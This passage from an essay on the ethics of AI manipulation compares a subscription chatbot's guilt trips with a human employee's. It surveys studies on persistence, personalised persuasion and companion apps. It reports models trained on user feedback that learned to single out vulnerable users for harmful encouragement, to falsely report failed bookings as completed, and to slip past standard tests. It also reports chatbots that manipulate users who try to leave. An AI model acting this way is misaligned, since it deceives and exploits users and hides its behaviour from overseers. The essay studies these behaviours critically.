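The chance can also change from one message to the next. If each refusal makes the next message a tenth less likely to work (3%, then 2.7%, then 2.43%), thirty messages have only about a 25% chance of persuading Clara, and going on forever would raise this to 26%. But if each refusal wears her down, so that the next message is a tenth more likely to work, she is almost certain to give in by the thirtieth.

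Some evidence suggests that AI becomes less persuasive with repetition. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer ten quiz questions correctly while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The partner was either a person who earned money for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. People went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the human persuaders 59.9%. But Claude's lead shrank by about a point per question, from about 13 points on the first, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. The human persuaders did about as well at the end as at the start.

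Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently stuck to the right answer against Claude's advice, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount what Claude told them.

So the attempts were not independent. But each of the ten attempts was meant to influence a different answer, whereas Clara's chatbot keeps asking for the same thing. The experiment shows that a persuader can lose credibility over repeated attempts, which is only part of what would happen over Clara's thirty days.

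People may also need to find out that they have been misled before they become more sceptical. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, people followed a consistently accurate adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, people followed the wrong adviser 48% of the time, no less often than they followed the accurate one.

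Nobody will tell Clara whether her study group really minds her leaving, but she knows how many messages she has received, and that may be enough to make her suspicious.

### Worn-down resistance

The philosopher Michael Cholbi, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that persistence could make people easier to manipulate. He draws on what psychologists call "ego depletion", the idea that willpower is limited, so using self-control on one task leaves less for the next. Cholbi argues that someone whose resistance has run down may form intentions that don't reflect what she values. On this account, Clara might give in on the thirtieth day without having changed her mind about the course.

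*Draining the Will to Make the Sale* (2017) argues that marketing that exploits ego depletion is wrong for the same reason as spiking someone's drink to impair their judgment. The analogy supports the view that manipulation by an AI is morally the same as manipulation by a human, because a spiked drink does the same damage whether a barman or a machine prepared it.

However, it is now doubtful that ego depletion has much effect, if any. In a typical experiment, some people do a task that demands self-control, others do an easier one, and then everyone does a demanding second task. According to *Cognitive Reserve?*, the first major meta-analysis covered 198 comparisons and found a robust, medium-sized effect. Carter and McCullough then found strong evidence of publication bias, which arises when successful experiments are more likely to be published than failed ones. When they corrected for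 it, the effect disappeared and even slightly reversed.

Joint experiments by many laboratories have also failed to find a significant effect. Other preregistered experiments, with methods fixed in advance, have found one, but *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* notes that it was smaller than expected. The editorial *Effort-based decision-making and cognitive fatigue* reports that Englert and Bertrams criticise the replication studies' approach and want clearer definitions of what the theory is about. Another proposal is that only people who believe their willpower is limited become depleted. In *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023) describe the original evidence for this, from 60 participants, as shaky.

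The case against nagging doesn't depend on ego depletion, because on the pressure account, nagging works by making it unpleasant to keep refusing. Clara might give in on the tenth day with her willpower undiminished, just as Ruth might reasonably pay £12 to end an unpleasant chat. *Manipulation, character, and ego depletion*, a reply to Cholbi, makes the related point that the ego depletion experiments didn't control for what people judged best all things considered, so they can't show that this judgment played no part when people gave in.

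Tirelessness changes who can outlast whom. When Dave nags Ruth, he uses up his own time as well as hers, and she can hope that he will get bored first. Clara can't hope for that from the chatbot. She can block it, but if she argues with it, she is the only one losing time.

### Speed and volume

A tireless persuader can also say more in the same conversation. The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. Unlike the comparisons between chatbots and campaign adverts, these experiments compared the AI with skilled human persuaders who had as much time to talk.

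In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the partner was a person or one of several leading AI models. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a 1,154-person persuasion tournament. It also beat professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, by 5.9 points. The strongest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000, but the AI beat them by 4.6 points.

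For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw which of their earlier conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers then made the AI wait about as long as a debater and write about as much, and its advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

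The researchers think the AI was more persuasive mainly because it could provide more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive. But the number of claims can't explain everything, because the slowed AI made more than twice as many as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of four or five.

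Stamina doesn't explain the AI's advantage either. The human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but they showed no sign of tiring, and the slowed AI's conversations had about as many turns as those at full speed. If fatigue makes people worse at persuading, it probably does so only in sessions longer than these.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers. When the researchers contacted people again months later, most of the effects had faded. The AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on whether people chose to donate again. An AI could easily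 hold repeated conversations, which might sustain these effects, but Hackenburg and colleagues have not yet tested this.

These experiments measured persuasion by information, not manipulation. The researchers told the AI to rely on information in the first three experiments, and in the fourth to explain what a donation would achieve. So the results don't show that an AI's guilt trips work better than a person's. More facts can strengthen an argument for a policy, but a 294-word guilt trip might well be less effective than a ten-word one.

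Still, the line between informing someone and overwhelming her isn't always clear. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and whether people felt lied to hardly depended on what share of their partner's claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections. A company that used a flood of claims for that purpose would be bypassing people's reasoning even if every claim was true.

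The results also imply that "identical" tactics must match in amount and pace as well as kind. The AI and the debaters both used facts and arguments to try to change people's minds, but the AI delivered 37 claims instantly, while the debaters typed four or five over several minutes. When speed and length were similar, so were the effects, as a defender of parity would expect. The original cancellation case meets this requirement, since Ruth and Clara each read the same six messages.

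### The chatbot that answers every goodbye

Companion apps come closer to manipulation by persistence, because their pressure begins after the user has said she is leaving. De Freitas and colleagues tested the plea not to leave alongside other manipulative replies to a goodbye, and the plea was the least effective. The most effective was a hint that the chatbot was holding something back: "before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who got this reply stayed for an average of 98 seconds, more than twice as long as after the plea. They sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 after a polite farewell.

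Curiosity explained the effect of the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages that followed the other tactics, as people wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the user answered one of these messages. In about three quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the user replied politely. One person told the chatbot to take care of itself too, after several pleas from it.

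Politeness makes people vulnerable here because both sides normally help end a conversation. If you write "Take care!" to a friend, the friend eventually stops replying. A chatbot that answers every message and tries to keep the user each time never stops, so someone who feels it would be rude to leave a message unanswered could go on saying goodbye indefinitely. A clingy friend can also do this, but only until the friend needs to sleep.

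It's still unknown how people would react if this happened every night. In a follow-up to the experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need a long acquaintance.

Some users would presumably get fed up. In another experiment, people read one of the chatbot's replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 70 out of 100 after the needy plea, 46 after a neutral farewell, and 43 after the hint. If an app's maker kept whatever tactics retained the most users, it might drop the pleading but would probably keep the hint.

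### Relay teams and longer acts

People can also persist without tiring, by working in shifts. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender that used both people and AI to phone borrowers who had missed a payment. When people made the calls, a borrower who had neither paid nor promised to pay got a different caller each day. The human team also called more often than the AI, by nearly one call per day.

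The human team was also more effective. The company randomly assigned borrowers to AI or human callers for the first five days. By the fifth day, the AI had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue money. People then took over all the cases, and the gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but barely narrowed after that over the rest of the year. Borrowers made fewer promises to the AI and broke more of those they made.

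The software dates from around 2021 and was much less capable than current models, so this is weak evidence about what AI can do now. The borrowers also owed the money, and reminding someone of a debt needn't be manipulative. But the case shows that human organisations can be as persistent as a machine, and that persistence alone doesn't make a caller effective.

To test whether tirelessness in itself makes manipulation worse, suppose five employees take turns messaging Ruth, so that she gets the same thirty messages as Clara, on the same days and with the same instant replies. It is hard to think of a complaint Clara could make that Ruth couldn't. If Ruth gets only six messages, the company has treated Clara worse, but only because it has done more to her. Tirelessness therefore makes it possible to manipulate someone for longer, but doesn't make the same manipulation worse.

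However, if Clara knows that the chatbot will never give up, its first message may put more pressure on her than the same words from Dave, because she can't expect to wait it out. That seems right, but it doesn't count against the parity argument, which only covers acts with the same effect. Ruth would feel the same extra pressure if she knew about the relay team.

Fatigue and wages limit how long companies find it worthwhile to nag people. Thirty messages might take an employee an hour, at a cost of £15. If they had a 60% chance of earning the company another £36, they would bring in £21.60 on average and be worth sending. If the chance was 25%, they would bring in only £9 on average, and the company would lose money. A chatbot that could send them for a few pence would make a profit on average in both cases. Companies that switch to chatbots will therefore probably nag more customers for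 longer, which makes the practice worse even though each message is no worse than before.

Automation also makes it easier for a company to decide when to stop. Dave stops when he has had enough, which his manager can't fully control, but the company could limit a chatbot to six messages with one line in its instructions.

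## Tactics fitted to each user

So far the company has sent everyone the same messages, but customers have different weak points. The message about the study group might keep Clara paying but annoy Nadia, who would have stayed if the chatbot had praised her accent. If the company knew which message would work on each of them, it could keep both.

### The loop

A system that fits its tactics to each user starts with data about the customer, such as her age, the lessons she has missed and anything she has typed into the chat. It uses this data to predict how likely she is to stay after each message it could send, and sends the one it predicts is most likely to keep her. Then it records what she does and uses the result to improve its later choices for her and for customers like her.

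The system sends the customer whichever message m maximizes P(stays | m, x), the predicted probability that she stays given x, what the system knows about her. This objective doesn't include whether m gives her a good reason to stay. The system will tell her about a cheaper plan that would suit her if that is the surest way to keep her, but it will shame her if shaming works slightly better. On Klenk's account, this kind of indifference to reasons is what makes influence manipulative. The company could restrict the system to true and relevant messages, but it would probably lose some customers.

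Suppose half of a company's customers stay 10% of the time after a guilt trip and 2% of the time after flattery, and the other half do the reverse. If the company sends everyone the guilt trip, it keeps (10% + 2%) / 2 = 6% of them, and flattering everyone would work equally well. If it knows which half each customer belongs to, it can use the more effective tactic on each and keep 10%.

A real system would sometimes misjudge people. If it is right about a share p of its customers, it keeps 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p per cent of them. It keeps 7.6% if it is right about seven in ten, and 6% if it is only guessing. If it is wrong more often than right, it does worse than a company that sends everyone the same message. The gain also depends on how much customers differ. If guilt worked better than flattery on all of them, the company would send everyone the guilt trip, and knowing more about them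 wouldn't help it choose.

The system can also learn during the conversation. If it knows nothing about Clara and tries guilt first, her refusal is only weak evidence, because most guilt-prone customers refuse too. The probability that she is guilt-prone falls from 50% to about 48%. That is still enough to make the system switch to flattery, which now has a 6.2% chance of keeping her, compared with 5.8% for guilt. It would learn far more if she wrote that she hates letting people down.

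Researchers have already built most of this loop for political arguments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the study of 19 models discussed earlier, used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how far each reply would move a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made freely downloadable models about 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale, though commercial models gained only about 0.6. Unsurprisingly, such methods also made the models less accurate, since they reward only a reply's effect on opinion.

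Predicting how one person will react is still hard. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the transcripts of 1,035 conversations between people and a chatbot that sometimes had a hidden aim, and asked them to predict how far each person's belief had moved. The predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46, so they accounted for roughly 15% to 21% of the variation. Adding people's demographics and personality scores clearly helped only one of the four models. The models could also read the whole conversation, whereas a system choosing its next message has to predict a reply it hasn't seen.

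### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

The evidence is mixed. In 2024, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported seven small studies in which ChatGPT wrote adverts, political appeals and health messages to suit people's personality, politics or moral values. The tailored messages were effective, and the paper concluded that language models could automate the whole process.

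In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent knew the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people who knew nothing about each other.

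The 81.2% figure combines the effect of having an AI opponent with the effect of tailoring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) misreads it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with personal data to GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was also statistically significant, but it no longer was after their *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so tailoring may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

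The much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that personalisation makes a model only slightly more persuasive. They tried three methods. One gave the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and the others also used facts such as age and party in training the model or in choosing its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the change in people's opinions, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

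However, even the "non-personalised" chatbots in these experiments could read and respond to what people wrote. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written in advance. Some of that advantage may come from answering each person's objections, which is also a kind of tailoring, and some from having more time to make the case.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (September 2026), Rahman, Cowan and Desai asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. When the AI tied its arguments to investors' own circumstances, such as their job, age and income, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. Adapting the AI's style to the investor's personality had no reliable effect.

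Investors who got the tailored arguments said the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more trustworthy or more likely to be right. Tailoring changed how they ranked the companies but had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest in them.

Tailoring an argument this way can be part of good advice, because an investor's age affects how she should invest. But Rahman and colleagues had assigned the AI its ranking in advance, rotating through all six possible orders, and told it to present the ranking as its own judgment. It would have used the same investor's age and income to defend any of the six. Each argument might have been relevant to her, but her circumstances had no effect on which ranking the AI recommended.

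The other study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots remembered the earlier conversations, others had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and the rest had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot over time, but personalisation made no detectable difference to this, and it didn't make them accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first day, people with the personalised chatbots were less inclined to take their advice.

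Tailoring can also backfire when it doesn't fit the reader. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that in one of its two studies, but not the other, appeals for donations raised more money when they fitted the reader. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of reader consistently did worse than generic ones, as the example with guilt and flattery would predict. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) raises the possibility that effective tailoring requires data on personality or moral values rather than demographics.

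Most of these experiments tested arguments. Good evidence for a policy may persuade most people to a similar degree, so choosing different evidence for each person would add little. People may differ much more in their weak points, such as a fear of being a quitter. If so, tailoring guilt trips would add more than tailoring arguments does. This is only a guess, but the small effects in political experiments don't rule it out.

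### Learning whom to target

A system could learn to pick out vulnerable people without anyone telling it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapist chatbot about a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a few were gullible or dependent and rewarded encouragement to give in.

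Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. To simplify, sensible advice pleases 98% of users, so a model does better on its objective if it can also spot the other 2% and please them by telling them what they want to hear.

This makes the behaviour hard to find. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language showed no difference between this model and the original. An inspector who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no vulnerable users. Filtering out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler tactics. In a travel-booking setting, a chatbot trained without the filter learned to falsely tell customers that failed bookings had gone through, while one trained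 with it learned to talk customers out of their trips.

Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, whose weaknesses may be harder to recognise. But their results weaken one defence the Spanish course company might offer, which is that it never asked its chatbot to look for customers who are easily shamed. If the company rewarded the chatbot for keeping customers, it may have given the chatbot an incentive to learn to identify the easily shamed ones.

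### Aiming at a known weakness

In the example with guilt and flattery, the guilt-prone half get the same message whether the system tailors its messages or sends everyone the guilt trip, and it works on them equally often. Clara might get the fifth message because every customer does, or because the system has predicted that she can't bear to let people down. Either way, she feels the same shame and loses £36. If targeting her wrongs her more, it must be because of how the system chose the message.

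Rudinow's definition, which mentions playing on a supposed weakness, seems to offer a reason to think fitted tactics are worse. A system that predicts Clara will give in to guilt comes close to supposing that she has a weakness, even if it has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. But a company that sends everyone a message meant to make them feel guilty is also playing on a weakness, one it supposes most people share. So the definition better explains why both are manipulative than why either would be worse.

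*Manipulative Actions* describes Rudinow's idea differently, as manoeuvring someone into a situation where she has very few options. On that account, tailoring would be worse if it left Clara less able to refuse. But this can't distinguish the AI case from the human one, because the message and its effect on her are the same in both.

A better explanation is that targeting exploits someone, or takes unfair advantage of her. Suppose one thief robs whoever is standing nearest, who happens to be blind, while another looks for a blind person because she won't be able to identify him. Both victims lose a purse, but the second can also complain that the thief used her blindness against her. It seems natural for her to resent this, even though one could argue that it only makes the thief more blameworthy. Clara could make a similar complaint about her fear of letting people down. Shen and colleagues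 likewise regard manipulation as especially troubling when someone tailors it to an individual.

The weakness can also be temporary. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Stahl and colleagues (2023) discuss a marketing study which found that American women tended to feel least attractive on Mondays and suggested planning advertising around such "prime vulnerability moments". They point out that a company could find these moments far more precisely by analysing each customer's data as it arrives.

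Taking advantage of a susceptible moment isn't always a serious wrong. Cohen describes a beggar who follows a family until they are buying expensive chocolates before asking the father for money. The father is embarrassed to refuse in front of his children, but he also believes in giving to people in need, so he acts on his own values when he gives. Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him, but the father has much less to complain about than Clara, whose shame was unwarranted and who wanted to leave. A teacher who knows that a pupil gives up easily, and encourages her before a hard exercise, has done nothing wrong. Fitting words to a weakness therefore seems to make an existing wrong worse, but not to be wrong by itself.

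The case against tailoring is stronger when the victim supplied the information in confidence. Imagine that Clara, practising the past tense with the course's chatbot, mentions that her father used to call her a quitter. When she tries to cancel, the chatbot asks whether she wants to prove him right. She talked about her father to learn Spanish, and the company has used what she said against her. That would be a betrayal even if she cancelled anyway. It would be the same betrayal if Ruth had told a human tutor something similar and the tutor had passed it on to Dave.

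People may confide in chatbots more as the conversations continue. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, the number of personal details participants shared rose from day to day. An exploratory analysis found that it rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants' own reports showed no such difference, so they may not have noticed that they were sharing more. By the end, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than friends or experts.

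Other data may reveal things the user never chose to share. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning it. People moved towards its view in 53% of those conversations and 26% of the others.

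This difference is large, but the study was small, and reading people's bodies may not have caused it. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, so it may have been more persuasive because it sounded more certain. The experiment varied the data and the instructions together, so it can't separate their effects. If the method works, it would let a company target moments of weakness that customers have no practical way to hide. Dave could do a little of this on the telephone if he heard Ruth's voice shake.

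### Con artists and abusive partners

People also tailor their manipulation, and some know their victims far better than any chatbot does. A con artist may study one lonely widow for weeks. An abusive partner knows after years together which remark will make her doubt herself. Those who consider AI and human manipulation morally equivalent can fairly say that no list of demographic facts compares with such knowledge.

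In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, human debaters who received six facts about their opponents did no better than those who didn't. This doesn't rule out that people can fit their tactics to someone they know well, because the debaters were strangers with ten minutes to talk, while an abusive partner has had years to find out what works.

The objection succeeds against the view that tailoring makes manipulation by AI worse than the same manipulation by a person. If a companion app and a partner both use someone's secret fear to stop her leaving, they wrong her equally in that respect. The partner has probably done something worse overall, since he has also betrayed her love. He may even tell her it is for her own good. Similarly, the models that Williams and colleagues trained almost always justified the harmful advice in their written reasoning by appealing to the user's well-being.

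But without the chatbot, most people trying to cancel a subscription would have dealt with someone like Dave, who knows nothing about them. A con artist who needs twenty hours to learn a victim's weak points won't spend that long on a customer worth £36. A chatbot can search the customer's past conversations in seconds and draw on what has worked on thousands of similar customers. Tailoring can therefore make a typical chatbot's guilt trip worse than a typical employee's, though no worse than that of an employee who had the same knowledge and used it in the same way.

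Tailoring also makes it harder for the victim to convince other people. An abusive partner's friends often find him charming, because he is charming to them. If the company sends everyone the same six messages, Clara can show hers to Nadia, who will recognise them. But if Nadia got a polite goodbye and a link to cancel, she may think Clara is exaggerating.

The company could give Dave the same advantage by showing him the system's predictions. If he reads that Ruth hates letting people down and sends the fifth message for that reason, he targets her weakness just as the chatbot targeted Clara's, and he knows he is doing it.

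## Manipulators with nothing at risk

When Dave sends Ruth the fifth message, he runs some small risks. She might complain to his manager or post the chat online. If they were friends, he would also risk the friendship. She might ask whether he would talk to his sister like this, and he might feel ashamed and stop. Clara can type the same question to the chatbot, but it has no job, friends or self-respect to lose.

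People who deal with each other usually have this kind of reciprocal vulnerability, in which each can hurt the other and change the other's mind. Someone who thinks its absence makes AI manipulation worse could mean two things. The causal claim is that these risks restrain human manipulators, so systems without them will manipulate people more often or go further. The moral claim is that one-sided influence is worse in itself, because it lacks the mutual terms that exist between people who can hurt each other. Only the moral claim could support the view that Clara was treated worse than Ruth, because both women got six messages.

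### What fear and shame prevent

Suppose the guilt trip keeps 5% of customers who would otherwise have left, and Dave earns a £5 bonus for each of them. It is then worth 25p a chat to him. If one customer in a thousand makes a complaint that costs him £500, the risk costs him 50p a chat, and he does better to let people go. The company earns £36 from each customer who stays, or £1.80 a chat, so it still profits if every complaint costs it £500 too. Dave's fear of complaints therefore protects customers from a tactic that would pay his employer. With a chatbot, only the company's sums matter. (The company could also overcome Dave's fear by raising his bonus above £10.)

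Conscience might hold people back even when they have nothing to fear. In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues asked some participants, who were strangers with no reputation at stake, to argue online for an assigned answer to a reasoning question, whether or not they believed it. On the final question, these persuaders won people over to a false answer 43% of the time if the persuaders had originally chosen it, but only 26% of the time if they hadn't. They also abandoned the assigned answer in 39 of 614 conversations, while OpenAI's GPT-5 never did so in 702.

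This fits the idea that people dislike misleading each other, but it may just be hard to think of good arguments for something you believe is false. In 41% of the cases where a human persuader gave in, they did so in their first message, so the other person had not necessarily persuaded them.

People who feel little guilt offer another test, though possibly a weak one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that antisocial personality disorder often involves manipulativeness, but it also quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who regards some patients' manipulative behaviour as part of the disorder itself. If manipulativeness helps to define the disorder, we can learn little from the link about what a lack of guilt causes.

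Vulnerability can also be a reason to manipulate. A jealous partner sulks because he is afraid of losing someone, and children often manipulate adults because they have no better way to get what they want. A chatbot without fears or needs lacks these motives. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit of six apps, the wellness app sent no manipulative goodbyes, although it had no more to lose than the other five. Having nothing at risk removes a restraint, but whether a chatbot manipulates anyone depends mostly on how its developer trained it and what its deployer instructs it to do.

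### Trust as a penalty

A manipulator without a conscience may still need to be trusted. In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Patricia Greenspan describes a colleague who seeks your agreement on serious matters by approaching you just before a class, looking agitated. After a while you catch on and treat his hurry as a reason to think before agreeing. Greenspan points out that the manipulator needs the target's trust and the target can withhold it. If people withheld their trust from manipulative chatbots, the companies behind them would have something to lose.

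The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people often fail to do this. The people who got no feedback followed the consistently wrong adviser 48% of the time, even though they had started out with the right answer to the final question and were about 95% confident in it. In another experiment, people who learned from feedback that the model had been wrong four times in a row still followed it 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about.

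The participants rated the model's reliability low, at an average of 2.5 out of 7. The researchers had told the model to mislead them, but the participants thought it was about as likely that it had made honest mistakes. Someone who believes a chatbot is merely mistaken has no reason to suspect the company that deployed it.

In the experiment with human persuaders, people ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human ones 65% of the time. The researchers didn't tell them which they had, but 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. Suspecting that their adviser was an AI didn't stop them from relying on its advice. They may have agreed with it more for reasons other than its being an AI, since its messages were about four times as long and used mathematics far more often. Because the human advisers were anonymous too, the experiment can't show whether people would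 prefer an adviser with something to lose.

A bad record reduced the AI's influence more than the human advisers'. On the final question, an AI that had been right every time persuaded people 90% of the time, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. An AI system can therefore lose a good reputation, at least when people find out the truth. That loss restrains the system only if someone who cares about its reputation can change how it behaves. The Spanish course company may not care much, since a customer who is cancelling was about to leave anyway.

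### Fair terms and everyday excuses

To support the moral claim, we need to explain what one-sided influence lacks. According to Greenspan, wrongful manipulation sets up unfair terms of social exchange, rather like price-fixing. We all let other people's reactions affect our choices, and usually we are right to. In one of her examples, psychology students train their behaviourist professor out of his favourite corner of the room by agreeing to withhold approving looks when he stands there. He is still free to stand there, and as a joke this is harmless, but in serious cases the manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over someone else's choice.

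If manipulation is wrong because it gives the manipulator an unfair share of power, it could matter whether the other party can do the same in return. Suppose two flatmates both sulk to get their way, he when she goes out too often and she when he leaves the washing-up. This isn't admirable, but each knows and can use the tactic, and either can propose a truce. Now suppose a companion app sulks whenever its user logs off. If the user sulks back, it has no effect on the app. The flatmates have the excuse that each can do the same to the other. The app doesn't have that excuse, so its sulking can be worse.

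That is the best argument for the moral claim, but it doesn't apply to Ruth and Clara. Dave and Ruth have no such give and take, only a contract that lets her leave. Since Dave never had the flatmates' excuse, lacking it doesn't make the chatbot morally worse than him.

Greenspan discusses other excuses for manipulation, some of which could apply to an AI. One is that the target has given the manipulator a role that allows manipulation, as we let a teacher motivate us or a friend cheer us up. Nadia could give a language app that role by asking it to nag her until she has practised for ten minutes. But the permission has limits. Greenspan imagines Ulysses having himself tied to the mast to resist the sirens, and his crew then using the opportunity to mutiny. If Nadia's app used her permission to nag her out of cancelling, it would betray her trust in the same way.

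Another excuse is that the terms were already unfair, as when an employee whose boss won't listen to her lets him think her idea was his. Greenspan calls this "compensatory" manipulation. The company can't use this excuse, because it already has more power than its customers. The chatbot can't use it either, if it has no interests that anyone has treated unfairly.

Cohen's defence of manipulation as a "social lubricant" covers milder cases. He stresses that it helps where rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. A host might tell a shy guest that he was about to open the wine anyway, because arguing that she isn't a nuisance would only embarrass her. Similarly, a chatbot might tell a nervous learner that almost everyone makes her mistake, when few people do.

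Whether the excuse extends to the chatbot depends on what makes the host's fib acceptable. If it is the give and take of social life, the chatbot isn't part of that, because nobody ever has to put a chatbot at ease. If it is the benefit to the guest, the learner gets the same benefit. Buss's courtship example seems to depend more on give and take, but the benefit seems more important in the host's case, since his fib is just as kind if the guest can never invite him back. Cohen argues that we can't judge whether something is good or bad without an account of human nature, but that doesn't settle the question, because only one party to the learner's conversation is human.

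So Cohen's excuse probably covers some of a chatbot's tact, unless there is a separate reason to hold AI to stricter honesty. It doesn't cover the six messages, which make leaving more awkward instead of less. Tact can also help persuade people of a falsehood. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the odds that a model persuaded someone who disagreed with it were about 80% higher when it flattered them, controlling for other tactics. This is only a correlation, and the models may have flattered people who were already changing their minds.

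### Scammers, psychopaths and large firms

Some human manipulators risk hardly more than a chatbot does. Imagine two scammers who use the same script to write to lonely people under false names. One might be arrested, and the other lives where the police will never arrest him. It is hard to believe that the first scammer wrongs his victims less because he is in more danger. Likewise, a burglar who risks being bitten by a guard dog wrongs the householder no less than one who finds the house empty.

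Perhaps what matters is whether the target can affect the manipulator's conscience, not the danger. Suppose Dave is a psychopath, so Ruth's question about his sister has no more effect on him than it would on the chatbot. If the chatbot's lack of conscience makes its treatment of Clara worse than the same treatment by an ordinary employee, then Dave's lack of conscience makes his treatment of Ruth equally bad. The moral difference would then be between manipulators who can feel remorse and those who can't, not between people and machines. A defender of parity can accept this, since being a machine would still make no difference in itself.

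A manipulator who can't feel remorse also probably doesn't wrong his target more than one who can. Ruth might find the psychopath more frightening, but she might think it worse if an ordinary Dave felt some guilt and sent the sixth message anyway.

Large firms are the most relevant comparison, because a large firm uses both Dave and the chatbot. A firm can lose money and face legal penalties, but it can't feel ashamed, and one angry customer barely affects it. So even with Dave, Ruth was dealing with a manipulator she could hardly hurt. But Dave, as a person between her and the company, might have relented. If one in ten employees gives up the script when a customer objects, a tenth of the customers who object are spared the remaining messages. A company that replaces its staff with a chatbot removes that chance, which makes its practice worse. The chance didn't help Ruth, though, because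 Dave didn't relent.

### Respect that goes one way

A different objection is that users give chatbots respect that chatbots can't return. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue that chatbots imitate human conversation but lack the moral and rational capacities that respect between people requires. Users still tend to treat chatbots much as they treat other people, and chatbots appear designed to encourage this.

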